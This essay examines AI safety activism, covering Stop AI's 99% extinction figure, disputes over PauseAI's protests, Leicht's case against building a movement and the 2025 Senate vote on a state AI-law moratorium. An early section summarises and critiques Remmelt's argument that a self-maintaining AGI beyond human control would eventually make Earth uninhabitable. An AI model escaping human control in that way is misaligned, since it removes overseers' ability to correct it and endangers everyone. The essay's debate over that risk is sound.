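In October 2024, Stop AI announced its sit-in at OpenAI's gate with a press release that put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) causing human extinction at over 99%. It argued that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI won't eventually want something that leads to human extinction. But a lack of proof that something is safe does not make disaster nearly certain. Remmelt, the Stop AI organiser who wrote *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, called this "a reasoning leap" and offered a longer argument.

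Remmelt first observed that complex machines fail in ways their designers do not foresee. An AGI that had taken over people's jobs would keep failing in this way, and no control system could predict and correct all of its own effects. Meanwhile, the components best at maintaining and reproducing themselves would spread. Hardware needs conditions that can kill people, such as extreme temperatures and various chemicals. He concluded that, given enough time, AGI would make the world uninhabitable for humans whatever goals it had.

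The part about repeated failures depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a fatal failure is p every year, the chance of at least one in t years is:

P(extinction) = 1 − (1 − p)^t

If the annual risk stays at 1%, the cumulative risk passes 99% after 459 years. If it stays at 0.1%, that takes about 4,600 years. But if the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the cumulative risk never rises above about 2%.

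A LessWrong commenter made much the same objection, arguing that an intelligent system would find ways to reduce its own failures and could split into parts that kept one another in check. Remmelt answered that a system cannot prevent failures it cannot predict. Another commenter noted that faults in semiconductor factories do not accumulate until everyone there dies. Remmelt replied that those factories have to keep people alive because they depend on a human economy, while an AGI that could maintain itself would not need people. This is a reasonable answer to the factory example, but it doesn't show that the yearly risk would stay high enough for long enough to justify the 99% figure.

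The press release gave no time scale for this risk, and it also said that some experts thought AGI could arrive that year. Readers who combined the two claims would think extinction was probably close. But Remmelt said AGI within a year made no sense. When a commenter put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at less than one in a million, he agreed as far as AI was concerned. His colleague who drafted the release may have expected AGI sooner. But if Remmelt's argument was the basis for the figure, the release misled readers by leaving out that the danger was long-term, much as the Pentagon announcement had by leaving out what the work was.

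The release also said that experts put the risk of extinction at 14 to 30%. Oscar Sykes, a commenter, pointed out that the median in the survey behind the lower figure was 5%. Remmelt checked and found that 14% was the mean. He agreed that it made no sense to combine it with the median of a smaller survey of self-selected respondents, and posted a correction.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI replied to *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* on LessWrong that he respected what the group was doing but strongly wished it would not tie itself to the 99% claim. He said that even its natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say they broadly agreed with Stop AI but did not think extinction was certain. If a journalist asked a PauseAI member about Stop AI, the member would have to endorse a figure she thought was wrong or spend part of the interview criticising an ally, even if the journalist knew the two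 groups were separate.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called titotal warned that readers would check what experts think, find that only a fringe minority believed the figure, and dismiss Stop AI as cranks. The comment scored 121, while the post scored minus 13. Another user, ClimateDoc, doubted that many people check. He argued that Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, had become successful even though climate science gives little support to talk of human extinction. Others disputed whether the group had based its case on human extinction. Even if ClimateDoc was right, the example shows only that a protest group can grow despite an exaggerated claim. A legislator's staff are more likely to check a figure than someone handed a leaflet.

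Remmelt told titotal that he broadly agreed with the criticism of the press release and would use it to improve later texts, but he continued to defend the 99% figure. One LessWrong commenter, citing the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, called arguments that Remmelt endorsed crankery. Remmelt replied that an insider's authority is not a reliable way to check an argument. He had a point, since Christiano's dismissal does not refute the arguments. But most people who receive a press release won't work through a long technical argument, so they have to judge it partly by how it looks and who believes it.

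### Honesty as a duty, accuracy as protection

Samin thought misleading people was wrong whatever the consequences, and wrote that anyone who calculates that deception would do good should ignore the calculation. He compared relying on such calculations to the thinking that led to the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange. His principle doesn't depend on that comparison, which is far out of proportion to an announcement that left out some details.

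He also proposed a useful test: organisers should want people to become more willing to attend as they learn more about the situation. The Pentagon announcement failed this test with Samin's housemate. The test needs a limit, because any flyer leaves out facts that might put somebody off. The most important facts are those about the conduct the flyer condemns, in this case what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon.

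A duty of honesty does less to rule out sincere mistakes. If Stop AI's members really believed that extinction was more than 99% likely, they were not lying when they said so, however weak their reasoning. A more practical argument for accuracy also applies to honest errors. Jason argued that people who conclude that both sides are spinning the facts tend to do nothing, which helps the more powerful side. The side that can reach more people also has an advantage in a contest of spin. He gave the example, from his legal work, of a judge who catches a lawyer hiding unfavourable facts two or three times and then distrusts everything else that lawyer submits.

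It is hard to tell how much damage the two errors did. Nobody in these discussions pointed to a journalist, legislator or company spokesperson who had used either error against the activists. The known critics were sympathisers who had read the material closely. Habryka had been to an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one partly because of the messaging. He also worried that organisers would treat his presence at future events as support for unrelated demands. So the clearest damage was lost support among people already worried about AI. These people are closer to Jason's judge than a passer-by is, because they see repeated statements from the same group. Legislators' staff do too if a protest group lobbies them regularly.

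### The activists' reply

Activists can fairly object that critics hold volunteers to a standard no AI company meets. Elmore described herself as a "one woman show" on media communications, with volunteers helping. She was opposing a company with far more money and staff, which by her group's account had changed its policy without telling anyone. She found the charter error herself and publicly corrected it, but she ended the evening of the protest in tears over Samin's accusation.

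This is a good reason to be gentler with volunteers who make mistakes, but it doesn't justify lower standards of accuracy or leaving mistakes uncorrected, because a small group has less to fall back on if people stop believing it. Jason recommended that Samin look at "just culture" in medicine and aviation, an approach to reviewing errors that focuses on causes and lessons instead of blame. He thought the post's title and tone had made that kind of discussion difficult.

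Activists also worry that fear of criticism leads to silence. In June 2025, on the thread where she had defended herself over the protest, Elmore accused effective altruism of having "a serious courage problem". She saw people who were afraid to oppose AI companies or lose legitimacy, and squeamish about describing the danger in terms the public could understand. She was not replying to Samin, but his post shows that speaking publicly can be unpleasant. If every mistake leads to a public argument about someone's character, cautious people may say nothing, which also leaves the public poorly informed.

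Two commenters gave this some support. One, who had worked at OpenAI, said that companies had made it uncool to say that racing ahead might well kill everyone. Another said that the policy professionals he met were extremely scared to mention extinction or a pause. But both were describing a fear of sounding extreme, not a fear of getting facts wrong. Pressure to look respectable contributes a lot more to that fear than checking a press release, which contributes little. Elmore, at least, kept speaking out, and said she would treat such criticism as a downside of visible advocacy.

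The duty of honesty also applies to insiders. *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* accuses many people in AI safety of privately believing that all progress towards AGI should stop while publicly promoting milder measures. Its main example is responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Someone can sincerely support such a policy and also want a halt, so "lying" may be too strong a word. But an insider who talks only about the milder measure can give legislators a false idea of what he thinks is necessary. Anyone who objects to the omission in Elmore's announcement should also object to this one, which makes these insiders sound less alarmed than they are.

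### Accurate without being mild

The Pentagon announcement could have been accurate without weakening its demand. Here is one possible version:

> OpenAI has dropped its general ban on military use of its models. It is helping the Pentagon with cybersecurity and is discussing suicide prevention among veterans. We want it to take no military clients, because we fear weapons work will come next.

This version is less than half as long as the paragraph it would replace, so lack of space does not justify leaving the facts out. It might have attracted fewer people, since some of the original's appeal came from the impression that OpenAI was already helping with warfare. Accuracy can therefore reduce support for a protest even when the demand stays the same.

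Elmore's fear about the future turned out to be reasonable. About two years later, OpenAI made a deal with the Department of Defense over the use of its systems across the military. Landymore, in *Against the Machine*, described a backlash more intense than any the company had faced before. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that OpenAI had reopened negotiations to seek more safeguards, amid doubts about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the 2024 announcement had clearly separated what OpenAI was doing from what the activists feared it would do next, they could have later cited it as a warning that came at least partly true.

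Stop AI could similarly have said that its members believed AGI would eventually kill everyone, that nobody knew how to prevent this, and that governments should ban it. This would have been accurate and still alarming. The group could have added that the median researcher in a large survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. The demand for a ban did not depend on the 99% figure. Remmelt himself argued that nobody should build AGI without a sound way to show that the long-term risk is tiny, and a 5% risk would not meet that standard.

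Critics can reasonably ask activists to present opinions as opinions, give the time scale and report surveys correctly. Miller's request was a little different, since a group might avoid tying itself to a figure its allies reject even if it thinks the figure is right. But a critic who wanted a convinced activist to give 5% as his own estimate would be asking him to misstate his view in order to sound milder. Samin did not ask for that. He brought his own sign to the February protest, encouraged others to go despite the messaging, and said he would have had no problem with a more general protest against OpenAI.

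## Whether street protest makes AI safety look unserious

A protest can look foolish even when its claims are accurate. In late November 2024, Eevee asked Effective Altruism Forum users for objections to PauseAI in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024). Marcus Abramovitch wrote the highest-scoring answer. Most of his objections were to a pause as a policy, which he thought very unlikely to happen and less useful than rules such as mandatory testing for dangerous abilities. But he also accused PauseAI of "juvenile stunts that make EA/AI safety advocates look less serious". He said that its protesters called Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic evil, and that this would not build the relationships needed to get anything done. He preferred work such as training researchers and drafting legislation like SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed two months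 earlier.

### What the protesters chanted

Another user, Yanni Kyriacos, asked for evidence. Abramovitch linked to the first video he found when he searched for PauseAI protests. He said the protesters in it chant that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral suck, and call Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reckless. Søren Elverlin pointed out that nobody in the video calls Altman or Amodei evil. Abramovitch accepted that he had "potentially misremembered", but thought he was still "directionally correct".

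The correction matters more than he acknowledged, because "evil" condemns a person's character, while "reckless" criticises how someone is handling a risk. The protesters can give reasons for that criticism. "Sucks" is harder to defend, and it does sound juvenile.

Ben West thought "reckless" was "pretty tame" for a protest chant. When he searched the web for protests in general, the first result included a sign about "one year of genocide funded by UT". He could easily imagine a movement that called AI development reckless and won an international pause. Abramovitch replied that this kind of protest makes the cause look ridiculous to indifferent or uninformed onlookers.

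West compared PauseAI with other protests, while Abramovitch compared it with the way AI safety researchers usually talk. Someone walking past has probably seen other protests and will judge this one by West's standard. A researcher whose colleagues might connect her with the protesters is more likely to use Abramovitch's. Abramovitch offered no evidence about the onlookers he had in mind, and people who know little about AI safety are unlikely to expect its supporters to sound like researchers.

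He follows the subject and still remembered "reckless" as "evil", so a less attentive observer could make the same mistake. In another forum discussion, a user blamed PauseAI when protesters interrupted a talk and called someone a murderer, then learned from a friend that the protesters were from Stop AI. Mild chants therefore protect a group's reputation less than its organisers might hope. Such mistakes are also a reason to check what protesters said before criticising them.

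West suspected that Abramovitch didn't want PauseAI to succeed. Abramovitch answered that he was unsure whether a pause was a good idea and wished the activists were less sure too. He had already complained that PauseAI had a "soldier" rather than a "scout" mindset, this community's terms for defending a position and trying to find out what is true. In *scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything*, the organiser who designed PauseAI US's campaigns replied that she had done so "with my scout hat on". She meant that a person can choose a position carefully and then argue for it in terms the public will understand. Researchers often treat visible uncertainty as a sign of seriousness, but few people expect protest signs to express it.

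### Policy work as professional football

An anonymous user, Throwaway81, defended the complaint about stunts by comparing AI policy to football. The professionals have practised, know the rules, work well together and are scoring some goals. Then a beginner from a casual league tries to join the team, or doesn't realise there is one. The beginner makes the professionals look bad to their opponents and waste energy guarding against well-meant mistakes.

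Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause, replied that this team had no strikers, that nobody was really trying to score, and that many of its players were colluding with the other side to throw the match for money. Throwaway81 called this "completely false" and wrote, "Sorry I can't say more." Colbourn answered that this secrecy was part of the problem, because a moratorium needed open discussion at the highest levels of government and society.

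People who work with legislators often have to keep their conversations private. But if they ask activists to stay out of the way because of successes they can't describe, the activists can't check the claim. Throwaway81 could at least have pointed to public achievements, such as the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. Colbourn's accusation was no easier to check, since he named nobody and gave no evidence of collusion.

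The comparison suits amateur lobbying better than street protest. If a volunteer and a think-tank analyst take incompatible requests to the same legislator, each makes the other's job harder. Throwaway81 said that PauseAI's staff lacked experience and relationships in Washington and might be meeting the wrong offices. Two well-connected professionals would probably achieve more for the money than a group of junior people. Elverlin said he would welcome an organisation of that kind, and Colbourn said it was hard to find experienced people willing to push as hard as they could for a pause.

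Street protesters can damage the analyst's reputation only if the legislator thinks they are connected with her. That might happen, but the football comparison assumes it by putting them on her team, which they are not trying to join.

### Looking like other activists

A LessWrong writer agreed with PauseAI's goal but objected that the group looked too much like other activists. The writer argued that activists have a bad name because they have damaged works of art, blocked roads and lied about their opponents, so people assume they care more about their cause than about the truth. PauseAI does none of this, the writer said, and the members they had met were good, thoughtful people. But its website had a slogan in capital letters, its supporters put a pause symbol beside their names online, and they protested outside company headquarters. The writer thought this would soon repel more people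 than it attracted, if it didn't already, and wanted PauseAI to change almost everything it did.

PauseAI could address much of Abramovitch's complaint by changing its chants, but better behavior would not address this objection, because anyone who stands outside an office with a sign looks like an activist. If accepted, the argument counts against any street protest. It also implies that PauseAI should suffer for what other groups have done. That may be unfair, but people could still react that way.

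The writer gave no evidence of how many people react that way. One commenter called the claim "huge if true", and another found the post too shallow to change their mind. The word "activist" can also bring to mind civil rights marchers, whom most people now admire. An experiment could test the argument by showing people the same message about AI, either on a protest placard or in a more neutral setting, and asking how much they trusted it.

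A protester replied that politicians ask lobbyists where the protests are. If that is common, a lack of protest can also make lobbyists look unserious, because they have no crowd to point to when they say that voters are worried. The reply doesn't show that protesters make a good impression, and some politicians may ask the question to refuse a request politely. But a politician who asks it sincerely treats protest as a sign of public concern, and is unlikely to think less of the lobbyist because a protest took place.

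### The fear of a bad first impression

In early 2025 a LessWrong user called Thane gave a more detailed reason for holding back. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, he argued that researchers, American policymakers and people who argue about AI online had mostly made up their minds, while the general public knew little about the danger but took it seriously when someone explained it. He wanted campaigners to concentrate on the public and suggested reaching them through newspapers, comedians and popular podcasts.

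Thane wanted a popular campaign, but he thought protest should come later. Drawing on a paper about changing public opinion, he argued that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all the first time. After a failed attempt, he said, they know more and are harder to persuade. He feared that if most people first heard about extinction risk from "those crazy fringe protestors", it would badly damage every later attempt to convince them.

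Elmore replied that it was "the backfire supposition that is baseless". Thane asked what evidence she had that small protests help. She said there was no good dataset, because historical cases contain too many uncontrolled variables, but she was confident in her model of social change. Thane had also suggested that people might associate a protest against technology with the Unabomber, who killed people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Elmore doubted that anyone but a rationalist, as many LessWrong users call themselves, would make that connection. She thought Thane was projecting rationalists' views onto a public that did not share them.

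Thane didn't expect most people to have a fixed opinion of PauseAI. He thought they would be wary of an organised group opposing something strange, and that an AI company could turn this wariness into dislike by encouraging newspapers to compare PauseAI with violent activists. A protest also explains little. Passers-by may learn only that the crowd is angry, whereas a flyer can give them a link showing that serious experts share the concern. By the end he was claiming less than in his post, saying that it wasn't obvious whether small protests did more good than harm and that PauseAI should try to find out.

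Neither Elmore nor Thane had direct evidence, but Elmore was asking people to accept a confident claim that backfire was unlikely. Thane also made a poor argument for his side. He said that many people in the community believed the public had these negative associations, and that this was almost the same as the public having them. But people who read the same forums can all make the same mistake about what the public thinks.

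A PauseAI volunteer who ran its meetings for new members suggested that, as a test, Thane put on a PauseAI T-shirt, hand out flyers in a busy place and record what people said. The volunteer predicted that most people would dislike AI, and that those who were suspicious at first would mainly be people who thought he was promoting it. The volunteer expected between a quarter and a half to be open to the idea of extinction risk, and others to care more about unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. The strongest objection would be that ordinary people can't change anything. Thane said this was the kind of information he had been looking for.

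These predictions came from experience, which makes them better than guesses about what a typical person thinks. Still, people who stop to talk to a volunteer are probably friendlier than those who walk on, and a volunteer may remember the friendly ones best. A conversation also gives the volunteer a chance to explain the cause, which Thane feared a protest would not do. A fairer test would be to question people who had just walked past a protest and compare their answers with those of people on a similar street nearby.

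The protests' small size limited both the harm Thane feared and any good they did. Elmore said the San Francisco protests drew a steady 25 to 40 people, so unless the press covered them, very few members of the public can have first heard of AI risk that way. According to an automatically generated summary of *reflections on pausecon 2026*, a later PauseAI protest built solidarity among participants but attracted limited outside attention.

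Legislators may be a more serious case. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. This is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, Thane was wrong to think that nearly all policymakers had made up their minds. His worry about first impressions would then apply to the people whose opinions matter most to insiders. Insiders would also have a reason to start those conversations before a protest prompts them.

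### Do large protests grow from small ones?

Elmore's main reason for accepting the risk was that "small protests are the only way to get to big protests". Thane had already described how small protests might grow. Some people will protest even if nobody joins them, others will come once they see that first group, and still others will come once they see the larger crowd.

Suppose 30 people in a city will protest alone, 20 more will come after seeing a crowd of 30, another 40 after seeing 50, and another 100 after seeing 90. Turnout rises from 30 to 50, then 90, then 190. But if those 20 people would come only after seeing a crowd of 40, turnout stays at 30 however often the group protests. So a city with plenty of potential marchers can have a tiny protest month after month. Thane thought campaigners had to make more people aware of the danger before such a cascade could start.

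Habryka disputed Elmore's claim from his own experience. He had taken part in protests over SOPA, an American bill against online piracy, and against a railway project in his home town in Germany. He knew some of the organisers and remembered no long series of small protests beforehand. He thought large protests usually follow heavy news coverage and discussion on social media. He also thought that a movement that goes many months without much growth probably won't start growing, and that there is little value in having started it early.

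Johannes Ackva, whose side of the exchange appears in *All of Johannes Ackva's Comments + Replies*, identified the railway project as Stuttgart 21 and pointed out that the protests against it could draw on southern Germany's long history of environmental protest. He added that after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, saw mass protests, while almost nothing happened in other countries. Ackva argued that PauseAI could be useful without growing steadily, as long as it existed when an incident made people worry about AI.

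Elmore said the Women's March similarly drew on years of organising and smaller demonstrations. That claim is easier to defend than her original one. Habryka agreed that large protests need the right social conditions, but he didn't think those conditions usually included years of small protests for the same cause. An organisation can prepare for a crisis in other ways, such as by building a mailing list and training local leaders.

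Since then, the protests have grown. The 2026 march past San Francisco's AI companies was several times the size Elmore had reported there a year earlier, and the February march in London was larger still. PauseAI's sign-ups quadrupled after the news about AI agents that August and September, as Ackva would have predicted. This growth counts against Habryka's forecast, though not decisively, because nobody knows how many of those people would have marched or signed up without the early pickets. The marches also drew only a few hundred people, which is far from a mass protest.

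The demand itself may keep turnout low. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests that oppose future superintelligence and make heavily qualified demands "can only rally so many people". One remedy is to ally with artists, trade unions and others who dislike AI for their own reasons. Matrice Jacobine objected in Eevee's thread that such a coalition might end up fighting image generators, which have little to do with extinction. A user called Jason replied that if people worried about extinction are too weak to steer a coalition, they may also be too weak to win alone.

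Campaigners could also try to skip the small protests. LessWrong users later discussed a pledge to join one big march in Washington, with a target of 100,000 people. Signers would promise to march only if enough others did, so nobody would have to stand in an embarrassingly small crowd first. One participant thought building up through smaller marches would be far more expensive. Another thought a smaller march would still make the news and bring more people to the next one. Elmore had told her critics that if they knew how to hold a large protest without starting small, she wished they would do it.

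### Lost credibility if no catastrophe comes

Jacobine also worried that the movement's reputation would suffer if the disaster never came. Colbourn had argued that even cautious estimates justified a halt. If there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives within five years and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone, the risk is 1%, and he said that no other industry could impose such a risk on bystanders. Jacobine replied that in the other 99% of cases, "alarmist slogans" would leave the people who used them with "extreme reputation costs".

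Jacobine gave no formula, but it is easy to write one. Let p be the probability that AI threatens a catastrophe soon, b the benefit of protesting if it does, and c the cost in lost credibility if it doesn't. On average, protest is worthwhile only if:

p·b > (1 − p)·c

If p is 1%, the benefit b must be more than 99 times the cost c. If p is 10%, b must be more than 9 times c. Colbourn estimated a 90% chance of doom from AGI and a 50% chance of AGI within five years, or 45% overall, in which case b need only exceed about 1.2c. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured b or c.

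Even a ratio of 99 to 1 may not be hard to reach. If protest had a real chance of helping to prevent extinction, it would be worth a good deal of embarrassment. Colbourn said he was "happy to bear any reputation costs in the event we live through this". He added that people would call the activists wrong even if their activism had saved everyone.

Jacobine answered that the harm went beyond embarrassment. If dangerous AI arrives later, as most experts then expected, people who remember a false alarm may ignore the real one, and the lost credibility will have made extinction more likely. *Explaining the Joke*, a LessWrong post written to counter such arguments, includes a similar worry that calling for a pause now could use up political capital needed later.

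This changes what c stands for. Let q be the chance that the danger comes later, given that it doesn't come soon, and let d be how much lost credibility would then raise the risk of catastrophe. Then c becomes q·d. If p is 10% and q is 50%, protest must reduce the risk in the early case by more than 4.5 times as much as it raises the risk in the later one. If p is 1%, the figure is 49.5. Colbourn's willingness to look foolish doesn't answer this, because other people would also bear the added risk.

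The size of d depends partly on what the protesters say. If nothing happens, that disproves a prediction of certain doom but not a warning of a 10% risk. Jacobine noted that PauseAI's protesters were not telling the public that the risk was 1%. A false alarm would also embarrass everyone else who had given the warning, including insiders who never protested, so d should include only the extra damage caused by protesting. Incidents short of catastrophe, like those that brought PauseAI its new sign-ups in 2026, can make earlier warnings look more credible.

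The formula also assumes that protest helps if the danger is near. A user called Tao doubted this and argued that a badly run campaign can do more harm than not campaigning. If b is negative, even Colbourn's high estimate of the risk is a reason not to protest. Colbourn asked who else was pushing for a global pause and might be harmed by PauseAI. Another user, Pato, asked Tao for examples from politics where campaigning had been worse than doing nothing, and Tao gave none.

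## The 2025 argument against building a popular AI safety movement

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) explains at length how campaigning could be worse than doing nothing, which Tao never did. It appeared two weeks before the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. PauseAI had recently made national headlines in Britain by criticising Google DeepMind, and MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety, had begun steering some of them into movement-building. Leicht thought this push was serious, well funded and likely to do more harm than good.

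Leicht's objection was narrower than his title suggested. John Sherman, who runs the YouTube channel The AI Risk Network, told him that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who could discuss the danger. Leicht replied that he had nothing against people who took up the issue themselves. He opposed funders and organisers who set out to create a movement, and he said nobody would need to build one if the public cared as much as Sherman believed.

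In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes rested PauseAI's case on the gap between people's concern about AI and the pressure they put on politicians. When a PauseAI volunteer in Australia first met with a politician's staffer, the staffer said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys had found that about four in five people were concerned about it.

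### Demands that go out of date

Leicht argued that nobody yet knows which laws would make AI safe, and that the answer keeps changing with the technology. It depends, for example, on how good Chinese models are and on how much computing power companies use to run models rather than train them. A think tank can drop a proposal when the facts change, but a movement's members commit to particular demands and judge their success by them, so a new demand can feel like a betrayal and lead to infighting. He said that if activists had built a movement around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a limit of 10²⁵ operations on training, their demand would have been unworkable by 2025.

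PauseAI is a fair test of this because its 2024 proposal contained both thresholds. The thresholds went out of date, but activists began to talk about halting frontier development instead, and their best-known split, with the founders of Stop AI, was over civil resistance rather than the thresholds. Few people join a protest because of a specific compute threshold, so a movement can keep demanding a pause after the details of its proposal are outdated.

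Leicht's example was the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people who supported one policy for very different reasons, but UKIP, the party most closely identified with the cause, did poorly after the referendum. A reader replied that much the same coalition had since regrouped under the same leader, complaining that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader could imagine a pause movement expanding its demands in the same way, and thought this might strengthen Leicht's case, since demands that keep growing seldom produce good policy.

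A movement also has difficulty telling whether it is winning. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because deaths were easy to count. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction that way, and some apparent victories may be harmful, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally. Think tanks have the same problem, but a few experts can change their minds faster than thousands of supporters can.

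If voters only want "AI regulation", legislators may satisfy them with a law that does little about the most serious dangers. Leicht therefore thought a movement would help policy groups only if they could plausibly tell a legislator that the movement would reward her for supporting their particular bill.

### Capture by other grievances

Leicht doubted that arguments about losing control of AI could sustain a mass movement by themselves. Organisers would have to draw on worries about jobs, inequality and the environment, and on dislike of technology companies. These causes have clearer demands and more political appeal, so they might take over the movement, especially in the run-up to a populist presidential election in 2028.

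PauseAI's own volunteers give this some support. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or complaints, but said the group still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. Someone who attended the February 2026 march in London, which PauseAI organised with groups focused on present-day harms, reported that PauseAI's speaker did not mention extinction. That is one person's recollection of one speech, but it is the kind of drift Leicht predicted.

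A coalition can also get concern about extinction into legislation. In the discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a LessWrong reply to one of Leicht's later essays, one view was that a pause would not cater to people worried about extinction and would lack essentials such as export controls. A commenter pointed to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centres, which would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to any country unless it has laws that protect humanity from existential risks, protect workers and protect the environment. The bill includes these other concerns without dropping extinction risk. However, they may make it harder to pass, because a country would have to meet all three conditions to buy the chips.

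A LessWrong user relayed a more cynical version of the argument from a private group chat. Activists who are new to politics might win a lot of public support, which more skilled operators could then take over. AI companies could set up a sham body to regulate themselves, use it to stop everyone else's research, and carry on with their own. The precedent was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to restrain American railway companies but may have ended up helping them suppress competition. Another reader replied that any attempt at regulation runs this risk, including one that insiders negotiate in private. The first user agreed that it was a weak reason to give up campaigning.

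### The Senate vote on state AI laws

Leicht's main example of public support that a movement could spoil was the defeat of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. House Republicans had passed a budget bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years, and Senator Ted Cruz championed the moratorium in the Senate. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), it was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers supported it.

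On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted to remove the moratorium. Leicht says 99 senators voted for this, which matches the congressional data in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) and the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. He is slightly wrong to say that they struck down an amendment, because they passed an amendment that removed the moratorium.

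In his account, popular opposition reached senators through Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and convinced 99 of them. The vote is poor evidence that so many changed their minds. Cruz himself voted to remove the measure, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. Democrats already opposed it and the Republican majority was slim, so a few Republican defections were enough to defeat it, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Blackburn had briefly agreed to a weaker version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal. After that, most of the other Republicans had little to gain by voting for a measure that was going to lose.

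The rebels talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, and their reasons had little to do with extinction. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some also worried about popular internet grants, which the measure put at risk. Blackburn said it could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Much of the pressure was openly organised. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, a majority of Republican governors signed a letter against the measure, and parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also appealed to lawmakers.

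So organised opposition did not look fake to senators in this case, probably because the governors and parents had an obvious stake. This is good evidence for Leicht's recommendation of narrow constituency groups, but weaker evidence for his claim that the campaign succeeded because it looked like a spontaneous grassroots revolt.

PauseAI also opposed the moratorium, and its side still won the vote 99 to 1. Leicht says in a footnote that the moratorium's supporters would have used PauseAI's involvement to discredit the opposition, and that they didn't only because its contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. He gives no count of calls or meetings, so the footnote is evidence of little more than that a well-informed critic thought PauseAI's part was small. No one can check what would have happened if it had been larger.

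### When organised support looks fake

The general argument is stronger than the example. Leicht points out that a politician who hears from 5,000 people worried about AI treats them mainly as a sign of what many other voters think, not as 5,000 votes. If somebody recruited the callers, they are weaker evidence of other voters' views.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a senator thinks voters are as likely to care about AI as not. Her office has an 80% chance of getting 5,000 calls if they care and an 8% chance if they don't. If the calls come, she should be 91% sure that voters care (0.8 ÷ 0.88). Now suppose effective organisers could raise the 8% chance to 40%. The calls should then make her only 67% sure (0.8 ÷ 1.2). If she can't tell which callers the organisers recruited, she will also discount the ones who would have called anyway.

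In the second case, the calls are still some evidence of public concern, but how much depends on how easily the organisers could have generated them without it. That would be difficult for a small group of volunteers and easier for a group with a large budget, which is why Leicht worries so much about funding. He says senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the main funders. Think tanks face this problem whether or not anyone builds a movement.

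Da Rui and Fournes argue that legislators notice constituents who take the time to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. But PauseAI has introduced Activoice, a tool that lets supporters send their representatives a personalised email in under a minute. The tool removes most of the effort that was supposed to impress legislators, so opponents could easily dismiss the emails as a product of the campaign.

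### Shared funders and guilt by association

Leicht also expected policy experts to be blamed for the movement's worst moments. Few people outside the field know its arguments or factions, so a protest may be the first thing they learn about it, and opponents will look for embarrassing statements to use against everyone in AI safety. He cited the harm that the downfall of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried did to the field, and called this a small media story compared with the coverage protests tend to get. That comparison is doubtful unless he meant only the part of the story that concerned AI safety, since the collapse of FTX was news around the world. Bankman-Fried had also given money to AI safety, which connected him to the field much more closely than an unaffiliated protester is connected to a think tank.

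Leicht accepted research suggesting that vocal activists can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He doubted that the public would see this distinction if AI safety funders had created the movement, because anyone could trace the money linking the protesters to the policy groups.

The large shared grants that worried Leicht do not seem to have reached PauseAI, which spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, according to Da Rui and Fournes. By comparison, Kairos, which develops talent for the field, has announced $50 million over two years from a single funder, Coefficient Giving. An opponent could still point to personal ties, shared forums or smaller donations.

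He advised funders to dissociate themselves very clearly from movement-building, to protect the more effective projects they support. He said training programmes and respected organisations should stay out of it, especially in public, and policy groups should not try to take advantage of the attention that a new book or a protest brings.

Instead, he wanted different organisations that each speak for a particular constituency, such as workers or artists. His model was Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress by campaigning for laws on child sexual abuse material. He argued that a narrow group is harder for other causes to capture, and that its mistakes do less damage to AI safety organisations if the public doesn't see it as mainly a safety group.

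Leicht's plan shares two of the weaknesses he finds in a movement. He complains that a broad movement may win laws that do little about the gravest dangers, but a law on abuse images does little about them either. Narrow groups could form useful alliances in particular fights, as the parents did over the moratorium, but somebody would still have to persuade them to care about extinction. If AI safety funders paid for groups that do not present themselves as AI safety groups, a journalist who found out would have stronger grounds to allege astroturfing than with PauseAI, whose name states its demand. The plan avoids this problem only if the groups really represent their members and would hold much the same views without the money.

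### PauseAI's answer and its critics

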